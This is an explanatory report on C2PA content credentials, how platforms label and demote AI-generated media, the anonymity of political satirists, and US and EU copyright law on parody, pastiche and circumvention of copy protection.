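Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported in October 2025 that five large platforms had repeatedly failed to label AI material in 516 posts it made on them. In March 2026 it ran a second audit with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the AI items, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images (14%) and was the only platform that had not improved since the first audit.

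Some of these failures began with the toolmakers. Meta is on the C2PA steering committee, yet Indicator found that Meta's own AI generator did not seem to add Content Credentials. It used an older kind of metadata from IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. IPTC reports that Instagram recognised some of these images as AI-generated, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. The upload device also affected the outcome.

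Patchy labelling is a problem for honest creators as well as viewers. If the implied truth effect applies to AI labels, the 90 unlabelled images on Instagram gained some credibility from the 15 that had labels. A comedian who declares an AI voice would then look less trustworthy than a hoaxer whose clip escaped detection. Indicator posted only AI material, so its audits measure how often platforms miss such material but not how often they wrongly label other material as AI, which is what photographers complained about.

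Uploaded media often loses its underlying provenance record. Make Influence, a marketing company, writes that most major platforms read the C2PA data to apply their own label, then remove it when they recompress the file. A company blog is not strong evidence, but recompression would break the hard binding in any case. Young and colleagues recommend that platforms preserve manifests and let users download the details or open them in other tools. Until platforms do, a broadcaster's signed clip will lose its signature when a viewer saves it from a feed and reposts it.

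### Evidence of demotion

Platforms have begun to limit the reach of AI material, and several announced rules in the second half of 2026. On 2 December Meta said that realistic AI images, video and audio need a label, and that it would limit the reach of unlabelled items. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that creators will get a notice and can recover eligibility for recommendations by adding the label or requesting a review. Accounts that repeatedly post unlabelled AI material will stop appearing in recommendations to new audiences. Meta exempts obviously unreal material and images with minimal edits.

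This rule is fairly considerate toward people who transform media openly. A comedian using a cartoon voice can ignore it, and one who realistically imitates the minister can comply by adding a label, though the experiments suggest the label would reduce viewers' trust. The difficulty is detecting AI content accurately. Instagram has warned that its systems "may not always get this right", and Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, expects more false positives. If detection still relies on metadata, it will flag a comedian whose software records the use of an AI voice but miss a forger whose software doesn't.

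The consequences of labelling can also change after creators have agreed to it. MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* (2026) reports that Instagram said in May that its label for AI creators would not affect distribution. From 31 August, Instagram began to restrict the reach of profiles that feature AI-generated people and lack the label. It still does not penalise the label itself, but creators have only the company's word that this will last.

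Snap's rule is harsher because labelling a video as AI-generated does not exempt it. In *Rewarding Authentic Creativity on Spotlight* (2026), Snap announced on 31 July that it would stop recommending wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its public video feed. Videos edited with Snapchat's own AI tools stay eligible and carry a notice. A comedian's dub of real footage might also stay eligible because it is not wholly AI-generated, but a fully animated AI satire would not.

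LinkedIn keeps posts that its software considers generic out of recommendations, although the author's connections can still see them. According to The Next Web, LinkedIn says the software correctly flagged generic content 94% of the time in early tests. The Decoder notes that LinkedIn has released no data that outsiders could check, and that nobody knows how often the software flags legitimate posts.

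There appears to be no independent measurement of how much reach parodies, critical excerpts or captioned videos have lost under these rules. The evidence for demotion comes from the companies' own statements. The rules described here penalise undisclosed AI, fully synthetic video or dull writing, and none demotes a file merely because its credentials are missing or broken. Strict provenance control in the full sense is still only a possibility on these platforms, and the case against it is partly numerical.

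### Why a missing credential is a poor warning

In an illustrative set of 1,000,000 uploads, with invented but not absurd proportions, 50,000 (5%) have credentials and 10,000 (1%) are deceptive. None of the deceptive uploads has credentials. A platform that treats a missing credential as suspect will flag 950,000 uploads, including all 10,000 deceptive ones and 940,000 honest ones, or 94 honest uploads for each deceptive one. A flag therefore raises the chance that an upload is deceptive only from 1% to about 1.05%.

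Wider adoption of credentials makes flags more accurate, but slowly. With the same 10,000 deceptive uploads, about 99% of honest uploads would need credentials before half of the flags were correct.

The calculation also favors the platform by assuming that no deceiver has credentials. A signature does not prove honesty, so deceivers can obtain credentials too. If 1,000 of the 10,000 deceivers did so and the total with credentials stayed at 50,000, then 9,000 of the 950,000 flagged uploads would be deceptive, or about 0.95%. That is below the 1% rate among all uploads, so a missing credential would be very slight evidence that an upload was honest.

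## Can an anonymous satirist or a small creator get credentials?

Suspicion of media without credentials would be easier to defend if everyone could get credentials. Whether the comedian who dubs the minister can get them depends mostly on her software. Certificate authorities issue C2PA signing certificates to products, so she doesn't need her own certificate, but she does need a program whose maker has one. If she exports the parody from such a program, a checker returns "Trusted" and she can usually stay anonymous. She probably won't get that result with a free editor maintained by volunteers, because they would first have to get a certificate through a process that suits companies much better.

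### Who can produce a trusted signature

A checker returns "Trusted" only if the signer's certificate traces back to an authority on the C2PA trust list. Conforming checkers must use this list, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*. C2PA froze an earlier, interim list on 1 January 2026. Files signed under the interim list are still valid under the older rules, but checkers do not have to apply those rules, according to C2PA's *FAQs*. Authorities on the C2PA trust list may now issue certificates only to products that have passed the conformance programme.

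SSL.com, one of the listed authorities, describes the process in *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*:

1. The developer fills in a form and signs a legal agreement with C2PA.
2. The developer shows that the product writes manifests correctly, and documents how it creates and stores signing keys and how it prevents fraudulent signing.
3. C2PA issues a conformance letter.
4. The developer sends the letter and a public key to a certificate authority, which confirms the organisation's business registration and contact details and checks the product.

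The programme has two assurance levels. Level 2 demands stricter controls, such as keys held in secure hardware.

C2PA charges no licence fee and lets each certificate authority set its own prices. SSL.com offers free Level 1 certificates, which last a year and include 10,000 time stamps, but only for products that have already passed C2PA's conformance process. In *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates*, the company's chief executive, Leo Grove, worries that enterprise prices would exclude small teams and produce a standard that only enterprises can fully use.

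The certificate is probably the smaller expense, though. Someone has to write the security documents, read the legal agreement and keep the product up to date as the requirements change. DigiCert, another certificate authority, compares conformance to product certification in Shanley (2026), *Why C2PA signing requires more than an SDK*. Both companies sell help with the process, so they have a reason to stress how hard it is. But IPTC (2026) wrote of "hard-won knowledge" after passing this spring, and a three-person project is unlikely to find the process easier. There seems to be no public figure for the total cost, or for how many applicants give up.

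### Open-source editors, artists and older devices

An open-source editor can already write manifests using free code from the Content Authenticity Initiative, but those manifests will be at best "Valid". To reach "Trusted", the project needs a registered organisation. Many volunteer groups don't have one, although a larger software foundation could perhaps apply for them.

The signing key is a harder problem. Anyone can read and rebuild an open-source program, so its developers cannot hide a private key inside it. They would need either secure hardware in each user's device or a signing server. A server costs money and could log every export, which would bother people who chose the editor for its privacy. Someone who modified the program would presumably also be running a different product from the one that passed. Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up* (2026) describes plans for a "minimal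 generator product", a working example of a compliant signing tool. It is intended for publishers, but a volunteer project could learn from it too.

An individual artist can sign without joining the programme, using a home-made certificate. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, suggests publishing the certificate on the artist's own website, so that viewers can confirm that the site's owner signed the picture. This suits someone like Banksy, who has a following and a persona but no public name. It helps a newcomer much less, because viewers have to find the certificate themselves and an ordinary checker will not return "Trusted". Under Paquin's draft *Web domain trust anchor*, a checker would display the web domain as the source and leave the viewer to decide whether to trust it. A satirist could then sign as her site, although the company that registered the domain might still know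 who she is.

Old equipment matters less to a parodist than to a witness. Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the programme's highest level, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. World Privacy Forum found one camera maker that planned to offer credentials only to selected news outlets, through a separate upgrade licence. Someone with an older phone can still use a conforming editor, but the signed history then begins at the edit. A parodist loses almost nothing by this, because nobody expects a parody to be raw footage, but someone who filmed a police charge loses the signed record of the filming itself, which is the most valuable part.

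### Anonymous to whom?

The core C2PA specification does not require a file to identify its creator. Early versions had a place for "identified humans", which version 2.0 removed in January 2024. A month later a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group, took over the work on identity. Under its design, an intermediary checks a creator's driving licence, social media account or digital wallet, then issues a credential that ties that identity to one file and is stored in the file's C2PA manifest. The credential is optional, and C2PA notes that an identity record may be pseudonymous or anonymous.

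A signature that does not name a comedian can still be traceable. A certificate shared by every user of a program identifies only the program, but one issued to a single device identifies that device. If the device reuses its certificate, anyone can see that the same signer made all her parodies, and a person who links her to one can link her to the rest. Google avoids this on the Pixel 10 by using a new certificate for each photo, so viewers cannot group photos by signer. But as Paquin points out, the certificate authority can always recognise a certificate it issued. A government that can compel the authority to open its records may therefore learn more about the signer than viewers can.

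Paquin has built prototypes of two stronger methods. One uses a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a fact about data without revealing the data. The phone signs the file as usual, then software replaces the signature with a proof that a valid signature exists, that the certificate was valid at the time, and that a trusted authority issued it. The published file no longer contains the certificate's serial number or public key. The other method, BBS, lets someone derive a fresh proof from a credential each time and reveal only chosen facts, such as membership of a press agency. With either method, even the issuer cannot link the file to the signer. But the C2PA specification does not support BBS, and current checkers must be modified to read the zero-knowledge version. For now, a trusted signature can hide the comedian's identity from her audience much more reliably than from the companies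 that help to produce it.

### C2PA's own ratings of the risks

The table shows how C2PA's harms assessment of June 2024 rates the risks that matter most here.

| Possible harm | Severity | Likelihood | Impact on vulnerable groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People with older devices or restricted internet access lose out | High | High | High |
| Niche tools struggle to join the trust list | Moderate | High | Moderate |
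| Creators have fewer ways to stay anonymous or pseudonymous | High | High | High |
| Laws use C2PA to enforce journalists' identity, which suppresses speech | High | Moderate | High |
| Authorities use stored manifests to enforce restrictive speech laws | High | Low to moderate | High |
| Employers' tool requirements force creators to disclose techniques | Low to moderate | Moderate | Low |

The assessors thought deliberate repression by a state was less likely than exclusion or lost anonymity but just as severe, and it would affect much the same people. In their example of lost anonymity, an activist accidentally leaves a location in a file and someone then targets the activist.

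C2PA says a task force assigned the ratings in an internal process, with advice from its own experts and from consultations by WITNESS, a coalition member. The assessment discusses journalists, activists and dissidents at length but has no separate entry for satirists, so readers can infer little about political comedy from the low rating for creative work.

### What the World Privacy Forum and WITNESS found

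The World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, reviewed the C2PA framework from October 2023 until mid-2025. Its researchers read the specifications and technical papers, followed public discussions among developers, and interviewed people who had built or tested C2PA products. They concluded that the framework directly affects privacy and identity, because products can add personal data automatically and every system in the chain can read any data that hasn't been redacted.

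They also found that the record of a redaction may reveal what kind of information was removed. An election specialist who had tested C2PA on an observation mission told them that wider use would increase "the threat of persecution through metadata", since a manifest can identify a phone and its owner. An electoral researcher expected warnings about unlisted certificates to confuse audiences and cause distrust, much as the "incomplete" mark did in the experiment by Feng and colleagues. One early adopter displayed credentials only if the signer's certificate authority was on the trust list. On such a service, a satirist who signed with her own certificate would appear to have no credentials.

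The review ended before anyone could assess the conformance programme, which opened in June 2025. Its criticism that C2PA had not published the criteria for the trust list is therefore at least partly out of date, but its concern about redaction still applies.

WITNESS's July 2026 report, *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, focuses on journalists, human rights defenders and filmmakers. According to WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design*, the report works through seven adversarial scenarios and is based on a companion research paper.

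In one scenario that Masnick quotes, a group that documents war crimes keeps its name off footage from a conflict zone but uses the same tool to sign its work openly in safer regions. Few people near the fighting use that tool, so a state can match the tool's signature in the two sets of files and infer who shot the footage, without any secret surveillance. A satirist could make the same mistake by signing her paid work and her anonymous parodies with one obscure editor. A program with millions of users would hide her much better.

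The report also describes a risk to viewers. Some checks contact a remote server, which can record the viewer's internet address and the time, so someone who checked a banned parody could leave evidence of having watched it.

The scenarios are fictional, so they can show that each step is technically possible but not how often anyone takes it. Interviews have a similar limit. A person who has worked in a conflict zone can describe a danger that an engineer would miss, but cannot say how many satirists have stopped publishing because of credentials, and people who quietly stop are hard to find.

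The three sources also overlap, so their agreement is weaker support than three separate investigations would provide. WITNESS's consultations fed into C2PA's ratings, and the World Privacy Forum then quoted C2PA's assessment in its findings. C2PA wrote in September 2025 that it had not itself requested any independent review of its specifications, although it pointed to public reviews by the US standards institute NIST and by the NSA and its partners.

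### Which safeguards are binding

C2PA argues in its defence that nobody has to use its standard, that any certificate authority meeting the published policy can join the trust list, and that critics often blame the specification for faults in particular products. Its FAQs add that the core specification leaves out individuals and organisations to protect privacy, and that identity belongs in extensions for people who understand the risk. This account of who is to blame is mostly fair, but it protects the comedian less than it might because she has to deal with the products.

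The rules that bind a toolmaker in practice are those C2PA can enforce by withholding conformance, and with it the certificate. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* describes tests for correct manifests, key handling, and protection against misconfiguration and abuse. Kaptur reports that the programme also restricts which metadata a tool may sign automatically. This restriction could protect privacy, depending on how strictly C2PA applies it.

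The promises about consent are weaker. One edition of C2PA's specification stated that creators "always have control" over the provenance data in their files, while another only "strongly encouraged" toolmakers to offer that control. C2PA's user experience guidance tells products to get creators' clear consent before collecting data, but C2PA describes its implementation guidance as non-normative, meaning that a product can ignore it and still follow the standard. Redaction is part of the specification, but toolmakers may implement only some of the specification's features, so a particular editor may not offer it.

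C2PA can refuse a certificate to a volunteer project that stores its keys badly, but a commercial editor that attaches the user's name by default may be breaking only a recommendation. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* proposes compliance mechanisms for the guiding principles, and lobbying for laws that avoid misuse. Similarly, WITNESS's *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards*, which draws on the group's years in the coalition, includes the need for oversight after a standard is complete among its five insights. C2PA already makes every applicant sign a legal agreement, so it could require that identity stay off unless the user turns it on, which would be a small burden for honest toolmakers.

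Even a strict agreement would not bind a platform that demands verified names, or a government that orders people to supply them. In those cases, the comedian needs legal protection.

### Anonymous satire and McIntyre v. Ohio

Political satirists often have good reasons to stay anonymous. A comedian may work for the ministry she mocks, or the minister's supporters may know where she lives. A pen name can also be part of the joke.

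The main US ruling on anonymous speech is McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission (1995), in which the Supreme Court voted seven to two to strike down an Ohio law that banned unsigned election literature. State officials had fined Margaret McIntyre $100 under the law for leaflets opposing a proposed school tax, which she handed out at a public meeting in Westerville, Ohio, in 1988. Some of the leaflets were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers".

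Ohio argued that names deter fraud and libel and help voters judge what they read, much like the modern case for attaching identity to media. The majority replied that the ban covered truthful leaflets as well as false ones, that Ohio already had laws against false election statements, and that a stranger's name does little to help readers judge whether an argument is sound. It called anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority" and listed Mark Twain and Voltaire, both satirists, among authors who used pen names.

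Justice Ginsburg, who agreed with the majority in McIntyre, wrote separately that a state might still require speakers to identify themselves in other, larger circumstances. The case did not involve digital records, so it does not settle when a court may order a certificate authority to reveal whose device signed a parody. A duty to label a video as satire or as AI-made, without naming anyone, raises a separate question about compelled speech. McIntyre would bear most directly on a US law that required political videos to carry their makers' verified names. It would not stop a platform from imposing the same requirement, because the First Amendment restrains only the government.

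## How does copyright law treat parody, criticism and remix?

Anonymity may protect the comedian from the minister, but the broadcaster could still object that she copied its clip. The broadcaster owns the copyright in the recording, which normally lets it decide who may copy or adapt it. The minister gains no copyright by appearing in the recording. Courts in the US and the EU allow some parody, criticism and remix without the owner's permission, but a joke about the minister is easier to defend in the EU.

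### The four factors in Campbell v. Acuff-Rose

The main US exception is fair use. Section 107 of the Copyright Act gives criticism, comment, news reporting and teaching as examples, and judges weigh four factors in each case:

- **Purpose and character of the use**, including whether it is commercial.
- **Nature of the copied work.** Judges are readier to excuse the copying of factual works than of songs or novels.
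- **Amount copied**, measured by importance as well as length.
- **Effect on the market** for the original or on its value.

The Supreme Court applied these factors to parody in Campbell v. Acuff-Rose (1994). The rap group 2 Live Crew had asked the publisher of Roy Orbison's 1964 ballad "Oh, Pretty Woman" for permission to parody it. The publisher refused, and the group released its version anyway in 1989, keeping Orbison's opening line and replacing most of the other lyrics with jokes. An appeals court ruled against the group because, according to the case summary in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music, Inc.*, it presumed that a commercial parody was unfair and thought the group had taken the "heart" of the song.

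The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held that commercial use was only one consideration in judging the new song's purpose, to be weighed against how far the song commented on the old one. The creative nature of Orbison's ballad counted for little, because parodists nearly always copy well-known creative works. The justices reasoned that a parodist may need to copy the most memorable part of the original, because a parody fails if nobody recognises its target. They also distinguished between replacing the original in the market and putting people off it. A savage parody may ruin a song's sales, as a savage review may, but copyright protects the owner only against sales lost to a replacement.

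In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*, the justices sent the case back to the lower courts, partly because neither side had shown how the parody affected the market for ordinary rap versions of the ballad. The two sides then settled. Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry, *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music, Inc. (1994)*, wrongly describes the decision as a ruling that the group did not infringe.

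The American distinction between parody and satire also comes from Campbell. The Court reasoned that a parody cannot work without its original, whereas satire "can stand on its own two feet", so satirists have to justify borrowing someone's work. The Los Angeles Times' *High Court Sanctions Right to Parody Works of Others* reported Justice Souter's warning that a takeoff that uses a song only to get attention would generally lose. Justice Kennedy agreed with the result but wanted a tighter rule that protected only humorous attacks on the original.

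Under this distinction, the comedian's dub is probably satire, because she is mocking the minister and using the broadcaster's footage only as raw material. If she were mocking the broadcaster for its deferential coverage, the same dub could be a parody of the clip. Even if the dub is satire, she can argue that the footage is factual and that hardly anyone would watch the dub as a substitute for the news. But the broadcaster could reply that she could have filmed her own impersonation, or that it sells clips to comedy programmes and has lost a fee.

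### A novel, a reaction video and a mash-up

Three later cases show how much depends on what the borrower does with the material. In Suntrust Bank v. Houghton Mifflin (2001), the trustee for Margaret Mitchell's estate tried to stop publication of Alice Randall's novel *The Wind Done Gone*, which retells *Gone with the Wind* through the eyes of Scarlett O'Hara's enslaved half-sister. The federal appeals court in Atlanta lifted a trial judge's ban on the book because Randall had used Mitchell's characters, scenes and some of her dialogue to attack the original's picture of slavery. The judges treated the novel as a parody without requiring it to be funny, a broader view than Kennedy's. One judge also pointed to evidence that the estate wanted authorised sequels to avoid interracial relationships and homosexuality, so a critic who needed a licence would have had little chance of getting one.

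Hosseinzadeh v. Klein (2017) concerned a reaction video, in which people play someone else's video and comment on it. YouTube comedians Ethan and Hila Klein had mocked Matt Hosseinzadeh's short film about a man pursuing a woman. Their video ran for nearly 14 minutes and included 3 minutes 15 seconds of his 5-minute-24-second film. The judge in New York found fair use because the Kleins kept stopping the film to criticise it, and their video was no substitute for watching it. She did not extend the finding to all reaction videos, noting that some are closer to a group viewing session.

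*Oh, the Places You'll Boldly Go!* combined Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* with characters from Star Trek. In Dr. Seuss Enterprises v. ComicMix (2020), the federal appeals court in San Francisco found that all four factors weighed against fair use. The book put Star Trek characters into Seuss's world without criticizing that world, and the illustrator had spent about seven hours making one drawing nearly identical to its model. The publisher also aimed the book at people who buy the original as a graduation present, and Dr. Seuss Enterprises already licensed adaptations of its own.

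The Kleins used about 60% of Hosseinzadeh's film, and the mash-up drew on 14 of the Seuss book's 24 pages, or 58%, so no one could have predicted from a record of the percentages which side would win. The critic in the opening example is in the Kleins' position, because the commentary is about what happens in the copied footage. The critic also copied a much smaller share, twelve seconds of a two-minute clip, or 10%.

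### Warhol and the purpose of each particular use

Some lower courts had come to treat nearly any new meaning or message as a strong argument for fair use. The Supreme Court rejected this approach in Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith (2023). In 1984, the photographer Lynn Goldsmith had licensed her portrait of the musician Prince to *Vanity Fair* for $400, for one-time use as the basis for an Andy Warhol illustration. Warhol made 15 further works from the photograph without asking her. After Prince died in 2016, Warhol's foundation licensed one of them, "Orange Prince", to the magazine publisher Condé Nast for $10,000, and Goldsmith received nothing.

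In *Andy Warhol Foundation for Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court decided only the purpose factor, and only for the 2016 licence. The justices sided with Goldsmith by seven votes to two (Ochoa, 2023, *U.S. Supreme Court Vindicates Photographer But Destabilizes Fair Use*). According to the Court's official summary, both pictures were portraits of Prince used to illustrate magazine stories about him. Because the uses were so alike and the licence was commercial, the foundation needed a "particularly compelling justification" for copying. It argued that Warhol's picture commented on the dehumanising nature of celebrity. But that comment had no bearing on Goldsmith's photograph, so the majority treated it like satire that doesn't target the work it borrows.

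The majority in Warhol v. Goldsmith expressed no opinion on whether Warhol could lawfully make or display the works. Displaying a picture in a museum can therefore be fair use even if putting it on a magazine cover infringes copyright.

After the decision, a satirist's fair use claim depends more on where she uses the material and less on her message. A comedian who posts her dub on a comedy channel uses the footage for something other than news reporting, which helps her claim. If she licensed the same dub to a news programme to illustrate an item about the minister, she would be much closer to the Warhol foundation's position, and finding the footage useful for her joke wouldn't be enough. Satire can still be fair use, but the satirist now needs a better reason for taking the particular material she used.

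Justice Kagan, joined by Chief Justice Roberts, predicted that the ruling "will stifle creativity of every sort" (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Dissent Says SCOTUS Ruling Against Warhol Foundation on Fair Use*, 2023). Lunney, a law professor, argues more technically that the majority repeatedly called transformation a matter of degree, yet gave Warhol's changes no weight at all. The majority could have found the picture somewhat transformative but held that Goldsmith's lost fees outweighed this, which would have left satirists with a better starting point in later cases.

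Lower courts have since examined copiers' reasons more closely. Debevoise's *Copyright's Big Year* (2026) concludes from three 2025 cases, Romanova v. Amilus, Lynk Media v. Independent Digital News and Media, and Monroe v. NorthStar, that adding context is not enough, because the new use must engage with the original work and must not replace it in the market. In Romanova, a website had republished a photographer's picture of a woman with her pet snakes. The federal appeals court in New York rejected the fair use defence in an opinion by Pierre Leval, whose 1990 article had introduced the idea of transformative use.

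Under these rulings, critics are fairly safe as long as they comment on the excerpt itself, but an account that posts the same twelve seconds under a new headline is at much greater legal risk. Travis (2026) worries about owners who use copyright or trademark claims strategically against art that criticises or parodies them, and argues that the law should leave room for such work where confusion is unlikely. These claims are a threat even when the owner would probably lose, because many small creators cannot afford to fight them.

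Courts apply the same four factors to archives and accessible copies. They ruled against the Internet Archive's lending of scanned books in Hachette, but allowed searchable and accessible copies of library books in HathiTrust.

### Parody in Europe after Deckmyn

EU law has no general fair use defence. The 2001 copyright directive instead lists specific exceptions, including one for "caricature, parody or pastiche". The Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for national courts, defined parody in Deckmyn v. Vandersteen (2014).

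Johan Deckmyn, a politician in the Flemish nationalist party Vlaams Belang, handed out calendars at a New Year reception in Ghent. The cover imitated a 1961 comic book from the series *Suske en Wiske*, in which a benefactor scatters coins to a crowd. The comic artist's heirs sued over Deckmyn's version, in which the mayor of Ghent scattered the coins and the people picking them up were now people of colour and women in veils.

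The judges required a parody to evoke an existing work while being noticeably different from it, and to express humour or mockery. They refused to add other requirements the Belgian court had asked about, so a parody does not need to comment on the work it borrows from or name its source. The mayor could therefore be the target even though the drawing belonged to someone else, and our comedian's joke would not have to be about the broadcaster. Much of what American lawyers call satire counts as parody in Europe.

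She would still have to make the parody noticeably different from the original, which could be hard with a realistic AI dub because the picture is unchanged and a good synthetic voice might deceive even people who know the minister well. An absurd speech may be different enough, but Deckmyn does not specify how absurd it has to be. National courts must also strike a fair balance between free expression and the copyright owner's interests. If Deckmyn's drawing carried a discriminatory message, the heirs had a legitimate interest in keeping the comic from being associated with it.

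US law resembles Deckmyn on labels. In a footnote to Campbell, the Supreme Court wrote that 2 Live Crew did not have to label its song a parody to claim fair use. Neither decision prevents a legislature from requiring a label for another reason, such as preventing fraud.

### Pastiche and the Kraftwerk sample

Remixes often aren't humorous, so remixers in Europe have turned to the copyright exception for pastiche. The test case concerns about two seconds of percussion from "Metall auf Metall", a 1977 track by the German band Kraftwerk. The producers Moses Pelham and Martin Haas looped it under Sabrina Setlur's 1997 song "Nur mir", and Kraftwerk has been suing since 1999.

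The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for 'pastiche'* (2026) summarises the judgment of 14 April in case C-590/23. Under the judgment, a pastiche evokes an existing work, differs noticeably from it, and uses some of its characteristic protected elements for a recognisable "artistic or creative dialogue" with it. That dialogue may be an open imitation of style, a tribute, or humorous or critical engagement. Wolters Kluwer's *All you need is dialogue* raises the question of what the separate parody exception still adds, since humorous engagement now seems to count as pastiche. The parody exception may still have some independent value for comedians because, under *Deckmyn*, a parody, unlike a pastiche, need not engage with the work it uses.

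The judges also held that pastiche does not cover every creative reuse and excludes concealed imitation and plagiarism. Nobody has to prove what the musician intended. It is enough that a person who knows the original could recognise the new work as a pastiche. IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* (2026) warns that lawyers on both sides will find sentences in the judgment that support their case.

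Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the test on 3 September 2026 and upheld an earlier Hamburg ruling in Pelham's favour. The sample has been lawful as pastiche since 7 June 2021, when Germany introduced a pastiche exception. Part of the dispute remains open, although Klassen-Rock (2026), in *Metall auf Metall*, treats the ruling as the end of it. Preiss (2026), in *Kraftwerk sample saga heads to next chapter after German copyright ruling*, reported that a decision on damages for earlier uses was expected before the end of the year.

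The remaining claim exists because the law changed during the case. Pelham's lawyers, writing in Legal 500 (2026), divide the dispute into three periods. They won the first, up to December 2002, when the song had most of its commercial success. For the second, from 2002 to 2021, the German court held in 2020 that the sample infringed Kraftwerk's rights (Heuking, 2026). The sample has been lawful again since June 2021.

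Kraftwerk's co-founder Ralf Hütter responded that calling a sample "pastiche" does not make it legal (Schwarzkopp, 2026, *BGH entscheidet pro Moses Pelham im Rechtsstreit mit Kraftwerk*). Germany's music industry association made the stronger point that if moving a recognisable sample into another genre and altering its musical setting is enough for a dialogue, it is hard to say which commercial samples still need a licence. National courts will have to answer that in the next few cases, and until then a musician who relies on the pastiche exception is taking a risk.

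### What a signed record could add

Provenance software identifies files, while copyright judges assess how a work is used. If someone had digitally signed a file of the song "Nur mir" in 1997, its hash would have matched in 2001 and 2010 and would still match today, although the song was lawful in Germany in 2001, unlawful in 2010 and is lawful now. An image file of "Orange Prince" would likewise have the same hash in a museum's catalogue and in a magazine's files, even though a court could judge the two uses differently.

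A manifest with a full list of ingredients and edits could be more useful for judging the amount copied. It could show that the critic used only seconds 40 to 52 of the broadcaster's clip, but not whether those twelve seconds were the heart of the report or whether the commentary needed them. An editing program can't record the effect on the market, because that depends on other people's purchases.

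A "parody" assertion in the comedian's manifest would carry little weight in court. American judges consider what she did with the footage rather than her private intentions, and the European test for pastiche also relies on what an informed observer would recognise. ComicMix could still have lost its case even if it had signed its mash-up as a parody.

A source record could help the critic more directly. The EU's exception for quotation, unlike the one for parody, requires the user to name the source and the author where possible. An ingredient entry would include both, although a court might want the credit to appear where viewers can see it. If the broadcaster complained that the critic had doctored the excerpt, anyone could compare it with the signed original. A remixer accused of concealment could also point to the record, though the work itself must still be recognisable as a pastiche.

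A provenance record can also be used against the person who made it. A copyright owner must normally prove copying, and a record that lists a work's sources would do that. This matters little to a parodist, whose audience has to recognise the source anyway, but it could harm a musician who alters a sample beyond recognition. The Court of Justice held in 2019 that using a sample in a form unrecognisable to the ear does not infringe the record producer's rights, so the musician needs no licence from the producer. But a provenance record that names the recording could still lead to a demand for payment, and some musicians would pay to avoid a dispute. A rule that made every source public would therefore do the most harm to work that copyright law does not restrict.

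People whose reuse is lawful may still have trouble reaching an audience. Fair use is a defence against an infringement claim, and it gives nobody a right to be hosted or recommended. Digital locks and automated copyright claims can stop a lawful reuse before a judge considers it. The EU's 2019 copyright directive goes a little further than US law, because platforms that block uploads for copyright owners must not block lawful quotation, criticism, parody or pastiche in the process. That duty concerns only copyright, so a platform could still demote a lawful parody for lacking credentials. Wolters Kluwer makes a similar point about music, where distributors typically require artists to confirm that they have the necessary rights. Musicians with a good pastiche argument will often still need a licence, though the argument may help them get a cheaper one.

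## What did copy protection do to lawful reuse, and does provenance repeat it?

Digital rights management (DRM) uses technical locks, such as the encryption on a DVD, to control who can open or copy a work. Since 2000, US law has forbidden people to break these locks, even when the copying that follows would be fair use. Critics of Content Credentials fear that they will also obstruct lawful reuse. A manifest doesn't stop anyone from opening or copying a work, so the comparison with DRM is fairly weak. The automated copyright claims that platforms introduced a few years after the US ban are a closer precedent.

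### The ban on breaking locks

Suppose the broadcaster sells its report on an encrypted disc, and the critic wants a clean twelve-second excerpt. Copyright law would probably allow the excerpt, but the critic has to get past the encryption first. Section 1201 of the Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), covers that step. According to a legal overview from the U.S. Copyright Office, people may not decrypt, bypass, remove or disable a lock on access without the copyright owner's authority, or make, import or offer tools for doing so. The critic would break the law by decrypting the disc, and so would whoever supplied the software.

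Section 1201 also preserves fair use as a defence to infringement, but this does not help a critic who breaks a digital lock, because breaking the lock is a separate violation. *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* (2026), a practical guide, distinguishes getting past an access control from copying unlawfully.

The leading case is Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001). Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, had posted DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs, on its website. Film studios sued, and the federal appeals court in New York upheld an order against him. The judges accepted that computer code is speech, but reasoned that Congress may regulate what the code does, which here was to decrypt films. They also found that fair use gives no right to copy a film by one's preferred method or in its original format. They reasoned that a film critic could still quote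 the dialogue, describe scenes, or point a camera at the screen.

That last suggestion, recording the screen, is the safest way around copy protection, but the recording does not keep the original file's provenance manifest.

Appeals courts have disagreed about whether the ban applies when breaking the lock has nothing to do with infringement. In Chamberlain v. Skylink (2004), a dispute over garage door openers, the Federal Circuit required a reasonable connection to infringement. The Ninth Circuit rejected that requirement in MDY v. Blizzard (2010), which concerned software that played a video game automatically.

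The broadest constitutional challenge to section 1201 failed in Green v. Department of Justice (2024). Matthew Green, a computer security researcher, and Andrew Huang, an engineer who wanted to sell a device for editing encrypted video, argued that the section violated the First Amendment on its face. The appeals court in Washington rejected the argument because much of what the section forbids is not speech, and the two men had not shown that its unconstitutional applications were substantial compared with its constitutional ones. A critic with a specific blocked project could still bring a narrower claim, although Huang lost an early ruling on such a claim over his device in 2022.

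### Exemptions that expire every three years

Congress expected the ban to affect some lawful users, so it lets the Librarian of Congress grant exemptions every three years. On the advice of the head of the Copyright Office, the Librarian may exempt types of work where the ban is hindering lawful uses or is likely to in the next three years.

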